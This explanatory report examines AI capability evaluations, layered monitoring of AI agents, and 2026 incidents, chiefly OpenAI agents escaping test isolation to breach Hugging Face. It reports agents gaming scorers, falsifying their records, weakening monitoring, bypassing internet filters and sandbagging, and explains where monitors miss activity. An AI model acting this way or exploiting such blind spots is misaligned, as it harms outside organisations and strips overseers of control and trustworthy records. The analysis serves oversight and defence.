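Tests become less useful as models improve, because evaluators can't compare the best models or measure further progress once they all score near the maximum. AISI wrote in April 2026 that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to use for these measurements, and by mid-May a model had completed both of AISI's networks. AISI plans to add active defenders and real-time responses to attacks.

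It matters less for an alarm that every leading model passes a test. The test has already given its warning, and evaluators can still use it to check smaller models or ones from other developers. But once a model gets a perfect score on the test for High, developers need a harder test to measure how close it is to Critical, and they need to have that test ready before the model is finished.

A poor score may also mean that the evaluators failed to find an ability the model has. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the 32-step attack, and its results were still improving at that limit. More generally, AISI has found that raising token limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A developer that tests with a low token limit could therefore place a model below a threshold that it would cross for an attacker who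 allowed it more tokens.

Better elicitation, which METR's template requires, makes tests less likely to miss an ability. No amount of effort can prove that a model lacks an ability, but strong effort makes a failed test more convincing. Evaluators can also set the alarm level further below the danger level to allow for what they missed. If they think that more computing power and better tools could double the length of task a model can complete, they should halve the task length that triggers the alarm.

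High scores need checking too. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by an unintended route may lack the skill the test was supposed to measure, although finding such a route can itself be a warning sign. Evaluators have to read what the model did as well as record its score.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. During one training run in 2025, the share of cases in which a model showed that it recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Models can also find clues themselves. When AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and one of the human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

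A model's ability to recognise tests is a much bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that recognises a hacking test still has to be good at hacking to pass it, but one that recognises an honesty test can behave honestly until the test is over. An agent may also mistake a real situation for a fictional exercise and do things it would otherwise avoid. More realistic tests help, and so does comparing test results with records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

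A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens capability tests mainly when the model deliberately does worse than it could. Evaluators can look for inconsistencies, such as a model that does well on harmless tasks but fails dangerous ones of similar difficulty. They can also train the model further to see whether a missing ability suddenly appears. AISI has run an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting underperformance. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey suggested practising detection by having one team hide an ability in a model and another team try to find it.

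O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies can benefit from understating a model's abilities if high ones would bring stricter rules. A company can get a low score without cheating, by putting less effort into elicitation. This is a strong reason to have outside evaluators run the tests, or at least check how hard the company tried.

Even honest and thorough evaluators test only for dangers they have thought of, because every step from choosing a threat to setting a threshold depends on somebody having imagined the threat. One survey respondent expected researchers to be able to detect abilities they already suspected, but thought unexpected ones could be "significantly more challenging".

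METR's template offers a partial answer by setting a threshold for general ability. A model that does well enough on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming must go through the full set of danger tests, even if it has shown no specific sign of danger. The threshold helps evaluators decide when to test more thoroughly, but not which dangers to look for. They can also search the records of existing tests for behaviour that nobody was testing for. AISI discovered its agents' unsanctioned actions because security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, not from the agents' scores.

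## Can AI agents be watched closely enough while they work?

Developers can record almost everything an AI agent does and have another AI model check the record within minutes. That is soon enough to interrupt an agent that spends hours breaking into a network, but not one that deletes a database in seconds. Much less is known about how many dangerous actions the monitors miss. OpenAI described its own monitoring system at length in October 2026 but did not publish detection rates, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

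### What a monitor can observe

An agent's actions are the most direct evidence of what it is doing. Each time it uses a tool, the surrounding software can record the command, file or website involved and what happened next.

A single action often looks harmless, so a monitor has to follow the whole sequence. In one of OpenAI's incidents, Australia's Medicare website refused access to an agent gathering public data on medical spending, and the agent tried another route. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, argues in *When AI agents slip the leash* (The Indian Express) that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by a new attempt as a red flag. He thinks current systems are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and agents that use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. He also warns that companies often fail to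 specify what an agent may do, so the monitor can only check its actions against a vague idea of good behaviour.

An agent's chain of thought can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, and can help a reviewer tell a mistake from a deliberate breach. But an agent may act for reasons it never writes down. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less reliable to monitor, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even harder to monitor in some tests.

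Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

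Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If a model gets lower rewards when its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, and OpenAI has seen this happen. When a monitor flags something during training, the company therefore leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, NDTV Profit reports. This helps keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, but training may keep rewarding the behaviour the monitor flagged. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors raise flags during training and uses this to decide whether to continue or change the run, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

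A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the basic method, which starts with a set of examples that people have labelled, for instance as harmful or harmless. Researchers record the activations at one layer for each example, then fit a formula that separates the two groups:

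**suspicion score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)**

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. As in the forecasting formulas above, σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds only one weighted sum of computation, because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. Tillman and Mossing also discuss a version that takes more computation, which first gives the model a description of what the monitor is looking for and then applies the probe.

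A probe learns from examples, so it may miss kinds of misconduct that the examples don't include. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect these. A probe also produces a score without an explanation, so a person or another model has to read the record to find out what happened.

All of this assumes the monitor keeps running. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A developer therefore has to stop agents from interfering with the monitor, as well as protect the agents' records from tampering.

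### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's monitoring system, described on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, combines all three kinds of evidence. OpenAI had expanded the system after its agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that it was not monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and each successive layer examines fewer cases in more depth.

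Layer 0 consists of activation probes tuned to catch as much as possible. Everything they flag goes on to Layer 1, along with a random 5% of the rest.

At Layer 1, an AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.

Cases that still look suspicious go to an investigating agent at Layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's full history, find out what a test was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one type of investigator for security incidents that may need someone to intervene, and another for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

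Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including tests, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It compares the agent's record with network logs, other system data and earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. If a workload has no Layer 3, Layer 2's security investigator can alert people directly. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

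The random sample in Layer 0 is much better at revealing a kind of dangerous behaviour that the probes repeatedly miss than at catching a single missed session. It covers 5% of sessions, so it has only a 5% chance of including any one session the probes miss. If they miss the same kind of behaviour k times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 51% for 14 misses and 90% for 45. The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many cases the probes have missed, since each one it includes suggests about 20 in total.

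Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models skip Layer 0 and go straight to the AI reviewer. This uses more computing power but prevents a weak probe from letting a dangerous session through. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

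High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. With a check every half hour, a person should usually hear of a serious breach within about 45 minutes. An alert that fast would probably have shortened the two-hour data exposure at Meta, but it would have done little to stop Amazon's coding agent from deleting a live system. Fast, irreversible actions must be blocked before the agent takes them, and OpenAI uses isolated environments and blocking safeguards alongside its monitors.

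### Gaps in coverage

Diario TI reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, test and environment in which models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra can use tools. OpenAI also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

False alarms are too common for OpenAI to keep urgent alerts on around the clock for everything, so only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can reach staff at any hour. Alerts for most other work go out only during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. A 40-hour working week leaves out 128 of the week's 168 hours, so about three in four alerts that arose at random times would have to wait, some of them from Friday evening until Monday morning.

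OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would remove the weekend delay, but false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work as well as waste a reviewer's time.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in July and August 2026 looking for weaknesses in an earlier version of the system. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed any misconduct in that traffic. They also found other ways activity could escape review.

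OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one fix. METR originally wrote that all of them were fixed, but corrected this on 29 October. The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary, and the testers did not examine the later expansion. The pilot is still the best outside evidence about the system, and it suggests that developers should measure how much activity reaches a monitor as carefully as they measure the monitor's accuracy.

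In OpenAI's own tests, which use recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, Terra and Luna. This was partly because OpenAI had written instructions to suit Sol. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the best monitor catches nearly all cases or just more than the others.

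Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar systems, in which probes screen requests with little compute and a language model examines the suspicious ones. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares the two. Anthropic's system looks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reads activations from every layer of the network, and examines both the user's request and the model's answer. It did well against simulated attacks. Google DeepMind's system looks for cyber misuse, reads activations from one middle layer, and examines only the user's request. Existing jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

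Both systems are designed to catch people misusing a model. Their results give little indication of how well a probe would detect an agent that misbehaves on its own, when the user's request may be innocent.

### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring is layered mainly because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of ten million agent sessions are harmful. A first screen catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second stage then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

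| Stage | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Genuine share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first screen | 9.5 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| After the second stage | 8.6 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |

If a person needed ten minutes to review each flag, the first screen alone would create about 1,670 hours of work. The second stage would reduce this to about 18 hours. Using the first screen to select sessions would also save computing power, because the more compute-intensive AI reviewer would read only about 10,000 sessions instead of ten million.

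Each stage also loses some harmful sessions. Of the original ten, the first screen misses 0.5 on average and the second stage dismisses another 0.95, so about one in seven never reaches a person. If two further stages each kept 90% of the harmful sessions passed to them, only about seven of the ten would reach a person. Later stages can't recover what the first one missed, which is why OpenAI tunes its probes to catch so much.

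With most detectors, a single very strict screen meant to avoid these losses would miss many more harmful sessions. To raise only 100 false alarms, it could wrongly flag at most one harmless session in 100,000. The second stage does better because it examines new evidence, such as the purpose of the task, instead of applying a stricter cut-off to the same score.

Adding a random 5% sample to this example would send about 500,000 more sessions to the second stage. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of those too, that would add about 5,000 false alarms. The sample would include a missed harmful session in only about one of every 40 such batches. Random sampling is therefore practical only if the reviewer makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary sessions than on suspicious ones. This is plausible, since most ordinary sessions contain nothing that resembles an attack.

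Monitoring is harder when the first screen flags authorised work. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports a test of a detector on the data company's own internal data. The company's reviewers examined 610 flagged agent sessions and confirmed 21 as misuse or as agents exceeding their instructions. They found that 561 were authorised work, two were possible detections and 26 needed more context. Genuine detections therefore made up at least 3.4% of the flagged sessions, and would make up 8% if all 28 uncertain cases proved genuine.

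Much of the legitimate work looked dangerous because it involved the same techniques as harmful work, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the detector's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context. These are a vendor's own figures for a detector aimed mainly at misuse. They don't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed, because the reviewers looked only at flagged ones. Still, the figures suggest that a second stage would need much more information than a list of the agent's commands to dismiss 99% of false flags, as it does in the invented example.

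### Groups of agents are harder to watch

When several agents work together, each can appear to behave properly while the group causes harm. For example, one agent might copy customer records into a shared folder because its task requires them. Another agent, told to publish the folder's contents, might then put the records online. A monitor that checks one agent's activity at a time might flag neither. Arora lists coordination visible only at the group level among the things that current systems tend to miss.

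The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 pairs and 1,000 have 499,500. A monitor can't study every pair in depth. Agents may also influence each other through files or code they leave behind, as they did in AISI's July cyber test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through an improvised message board.

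False alarms also become more likely as the number of agents grows. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless agent, a group of 500 harmless agents has about a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A developer could increase the threshold for raising an alarm, but faint signs spread across many agents would be even easier to miss.

OpenAI's later layers can connect such signs by comparing an agent's record with network logs and having alignment reviewers look for patterns across separate reports. But most of this happens after an earlier layer has found something suspicious in one agent's work. To detect a group of agents that each look innocent, a developer would also have to monitor what they share, such as their messages, files and network traffic.

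This is probably why O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated multi-agent evaluation so highly. Testing agents one at a time can't show how they will affect each other, and researchers can build small simulated groups without a large budget. OpenAI already tests whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests cover one way a group can go wrong, but not the shared-folder case, where no agent makes an improper request.

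Developers also need to watch agents in ordinary use, because agents may behave differently there than in tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would have guessed the opposite, and the tests alone could not have revealed the difference. Still, models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use.

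### Privacy and government control

A monitor that reads an agent's work also reads what users have asked the agent to do. The record may contain a company's source code, a patient's medical questions or a journalist's notes. Critics can reasonably object that a system built to catch dangerous agents could be used to watch their users, and that a government with direct access to it could search for political opponents as easily as for cyberattacks. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey wanted monitoring to stay outside direct government control.

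Privacy is a weak objection to monitoring agents during training and testing, when they usually work on the developer's own tasks. OpenAI, for example, can read everything an unreleased model does in a test without reading any customer's messages. Employees who use an agent at work have more privacy at stake, but they already use their employer's systems, and the employer can tell them what it records.

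When developers monitor customers' agents, they can limit who reads the flagged cases. OpenAI, for example, does not routinely send outside users' cases to its human reviewers. Where its monitoring system can intervene automatically, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. Alerting the customer works well if the agent has exceeded its instructions, because the user has good reason to stop it. It would not help if the user had asked for the harm, so developers still need separate safeguards against misuse.

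Developers can also remove personal details before a monitor reads the record. Snowflake replaces identities with temporary aliases and redacts sensitive data, and its system does not process a session if a final check finds any sensitive data left. The company stores the real identities separately so that authorised staff can follow up confirmed cases. These steps reduce casual exposure, but people still have to trust whoever controls the stored identities.

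Stronger privacy can make monitoring less effective. OpenAI honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can leave its monitors with less context. Its monitoring also does not cover every way outside developers can use its models. A pattern that develops slowly over many sessions may be impossible to detect if nobody keeps records of the earlier ones. A bank or hospital may still reasonably accept that risk, particularly if its own security team watches the agents.

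If governments cannot see the raw records, companies are left to monitor themselves, and they may prefer not to find or report their own failures. Outside testing reduces this problem without giving governments access to users' conversations. METR and Redwood Research examined whether OpenAI's monitoring worked, which is a different task from reading everything it collected. A company can also tell a government that an agent broke into a network, and how, without handing over unrelated customers' data. Privacy is therefore a strong reason not to give governments continuous access to users' conversations, but a much weaker reason not to monitor agents.

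## What happened when warning signs appeared in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools had already noticed related trouble three times, first about 46 days before the break-in. Each time, the work continued or restarted within days. OpenAI and outside investigators have both published long accounts of the incident, so readers can see where the warnings failed.

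### Three signs in seven weeks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other. But the agents shared one internal service for installing software.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the trouble to that service. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

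The lead times below run to 11 July, when the break-in at Hugging Face began.

| Date | Sign | Response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know what the team had seen | 46 days |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity | On-call staff advised that the test run need not stop | 14 days |
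| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service with partial fixes and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 days |

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and set up a new message board later that day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

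Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was at risk. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, OpenAI's tools raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI staff linked that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the company the same day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

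### Where the chain broke

The first of the four steps, detection, worked well before the break-in. The later steps failed in a different way each time.

The failure in May was one of communication. The internal team knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July.

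On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into the wider network, but they misjudged how serious this was. They also missed that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, which OpenAI found only on 5 July. Their findings about the message board had still not reached the leaders of the July response eight days later.

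OpenAI's response on 5 July was too narrow. It treated the problem as a software flaw and did not address the model's tendency to look for such flaws. Staff took the service offline, removed the credentials that agents had shared, blocked the route they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. But the model behind most of the later attack had been in training while that first board existed, and its agents soon found another way to leave notes.

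OpenAI had enough time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. After the alert on 19 July, it needed about a day to understand what was happening and block ExploitGym completely. Responding at that speed would have left five days to spare on 5 July and 13 on 27 June. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hugging Face had announced a real intrusion by 19 July, which made the seriousness much easier to see. OpenAI also took until 25 July to stop all use of the model mainly responsible, so six days' notice would have been only just enough if a full shutdown had been necessary. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from test runs that started on or after 7 July, so keeping those tests switched off would have prevented this attack.

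The reason on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Once responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym, they may have thought that explained it, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

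That would have been a natural mistake, but stopping the run for a false alert would have done much less harm than ignoring a real one, since it would only have delayed some test results. For the most severe alerts from its new monitors, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was accurate, so under that rule the responders' explanation would not have justified continuing the run.

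OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might also have failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is closer to the evidence in describing signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". Given the lead times, an earlier response would probably have prevented the breach, but only if somebody had understood that the danger came from the agents' behaviour as well as from the software.

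OpenAI found other warning signs, which nobody had been looking for, when it later reviewed its training records. During a run that contributed to the model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them. More serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also risen sharply. OpenAI was already using monitors that read models' reasoning, but had concentrated them on its employees' coding agents rather than on research of this kind.

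There was another warning sign in the test itself. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some were impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might have reduced the danger without anyone having to detect anything.

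### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, and the three spent six days at its offices in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found the July message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

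Many of these agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. They mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for the test's answers. In both accounts, the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat.

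The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents' preparations were visible in the same records. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings unless the monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. Which logs the monitors read matters because a monitor that reads falsified records could miss an attack it would otherwise catch.

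The investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did, and that evidence does not depend only on OpenAI's account. It provides much weaker evidence about the warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May, and almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The account of who knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

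The investigators also could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents made errors that took time to find. The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

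OpenAI did not pay for the work, though it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could remove non-public information from the published text, and the investigators say they disclosed every important removal. In a footnote to METR's edition of the report, they also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Future investigators could avoid part of this problem if their access did not depend on the company's goodwill.

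### Would better monitors have caught it?

OpenAI has made three claims about this, and the evidence for them differs.

OpenAI already used safeguards in its products that would have flagged the agents. It ran one of them, a system that reviews risky actions, on some of the records, and in preliminary tests the system would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's filters for customers' requests would also have flagged ExploitGym runs as unsafe. But ExploitGym is a hacking test, so those filters should flag any agent that does what the test asks. They would not help anyone pick out the agents that had escaped, and OpenAI had deliberately turned them off so that the test could run.

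In August, OpenAI also claimed that the reasoning monitors it had deployed by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October, describes a replay in which OpenAI's expanded monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. That alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

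The 30-hour figure probably does not count from the first internet access after testing resumed. OpenAI's own timeline puts that access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after that access would have come about three days before the leak, not 30 hours. The replay fits better with a separate escape late on 9 July. If so, it does not show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier access.

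Even 30 hours is much less notice than OpenAI actually had from the three real signs, which came 46, 14 and six days ahead. A clear alert that agents had broken their rules might have been harder to dismiss than one about network activity, which is a good reason to want the new monitors. But a replay can test only whether software raises an alarm, not whether the person on call would have responded properly, which did not happen on 27 June.

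A replay of a known case is also weak evidence that a monitor will catch the next one. OpenAI says it used what it had learned about the incident to make the monitor in its August review better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. If the October monitors benefited from that work, they were tested on a case their designers had already studied. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

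Suppose a monitor is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one would catch 95% of unfamiliar escapes and a poor one 30%. Because of the tuning, a good monitor passes the replay 99% of the time and a poor one passes 90% of the time. The probability that a monitor is good then changes as follows:

after passing the replay: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

after catching an unfamiliar escape: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%

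Passing the replay barely changes the probability from the initial 50%. A failure would have been far more informative, because it would have shown that the monitors could not catch even a case their designers knew well.

This case was also easy for a monitor that reads reasoning, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and one described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI has since reported that monitoring the reasoning of newer models is less reliable, so the same monitor could do worse on a similar attack by a later model. The coverage of the replay also gives no count of false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every agent would have passed the test. Diario TI notes that the test is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

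OpenAI often builds tests from failures it has already seen. It says in *How we measure alignment* that a central research question is how well such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations.

A better test came on 20 September. During a training run, an agent got around the filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that staff could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its safeguards.

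All four steps worked this time, in a live case that nobody had rehearsed. The type of case was fairly familiar, though, because OpenAI had spent two months preparing for agents that try to reach the internet, and its staff had good reason to take an alert seriously. One success also cannot rule out a detection rate only slightly above 5%, because a monitor that catches one escape in 20 has a 5% chance of catching the first. The case does show that a developer can detect an escape and respond to it within minutes, which OpenAI had failed to do in July.

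### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Other incidents in 2026 took anywhere from minutes to months to come to light. The published intervals do not all measure the same thing.

| Case | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September | 15 minutes | Escape to automated alert |
| Meta agent that exposed sensitive data in March | 2 hours | Start of exposure to someone catching it |
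| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face in July | 8 days | Start of break-in to OpenAI's alert |
| Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days | Time the tip went unnoticed |
| OpenAI breach in Australia | 84 days | Breach to OpenAI notifying Australia |
| Anthropic models that breached three organisations | 3 to 4 months | Earliest incident to public disclosure |

The Australian figure comes from TechRadar and probably refers to the agent that the Medicare website had turned away. It measures how long OpenAI took to tell the affected country. OpenAI may have noticed the breach much sooner, so the delay could have been in notification rather than detection.

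The last row has the same limitation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cyber tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company may have known about the breaches for some of the time before it disclosed them.

Anthropic's monitoring helps explain how such incidents could go unseen. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the company reviews part of its internal traffic only by random sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and the cyber-test incidents fell into that part. At that rate, it would take about 346 bad sessions to have an even chance of seeing one, so the sampling was very unlikely to catch three break-ins.

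Ordinary security staff and tools often detected the warning signs in 2026, rather than the people or tools watching the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI's July alert came from a tool that looks for unusual network activity. Security staff also discovered the AI Security Institute's incident that month. In the September case, by contrast, a monitor built to watch agents raised the alarm. Ordinary security work was therefore a valuable second line of detection, although in these cases it usually detected harm only after the harm had begun.

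Some warning signs appeared before any harm. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* recounts. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but was not sure. A near miss like this can be as useful a warning as a break-in if the company looks for the cause instead of just deleting the scripts.

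Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. The summer's incidents support this, and OpenAI's fast response in September is some evidence that a company can catch up. Six intervals are too few to settle the matter, and averaging them would be meaningless because they come from different companies and kinds of agent and are measured between different events.

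They also come only from incidents that somebody noticed and that later became public. An escape that nobody has detected has no measured delay, so the real delays could be much longer than the published ones. They could also be shorter, since a company may never announce the escapes it stops in a few minutes. These cases prove that a company can detect a danger weeks ahead and still fail to stop it, but they cannot show how often this happens.

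Outsiders can't tell whether letting the run continue after the 27 June alert was careless or a reasonable decision that turned out badly. OpenAI's on-call staff may have seen dozens of similar alerts, nearly all of them harmless, or this one may have stood out. Others could judge the decision if OpenAI published how many such alerts its staff dismissed during the year and how many of those later proved important.

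## Who receives a warning, and what must they do?

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can restrict the model or delay its release. But it can't repair the software in hospitals and power stations, and a rival may soon build a model with the same ability. People outside the company therefore need to hear about the finding while they still have time to prepare. European law and some American state laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but officials who receive a warning are often free to decide whether to act.

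### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a system for getting such findings to people who can respond. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research. They define dual-use capabilities as abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, some of which could also help defenders. The design borrows from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

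The system uses the finders, coordinator and defenders that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed. Anyone who tests a model could be a finder, including its developer, a contractor such as METR, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The coordinator would be a single government office. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power and businesses that make DNA to order.

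One office would receive the reports, because a researcher who unexpectedly finds a hacking ability in an AI model may not know which agency to call. Many organisations would respond to them, because protecting a power grid and screening DNA orders require different experts with different legal powers.

O'Brien and colleagues follow an imagined finding through the system:

1. Partway through training, a developer's evaluators discover that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help.
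2. The company reports this to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the working group on cyber threats.
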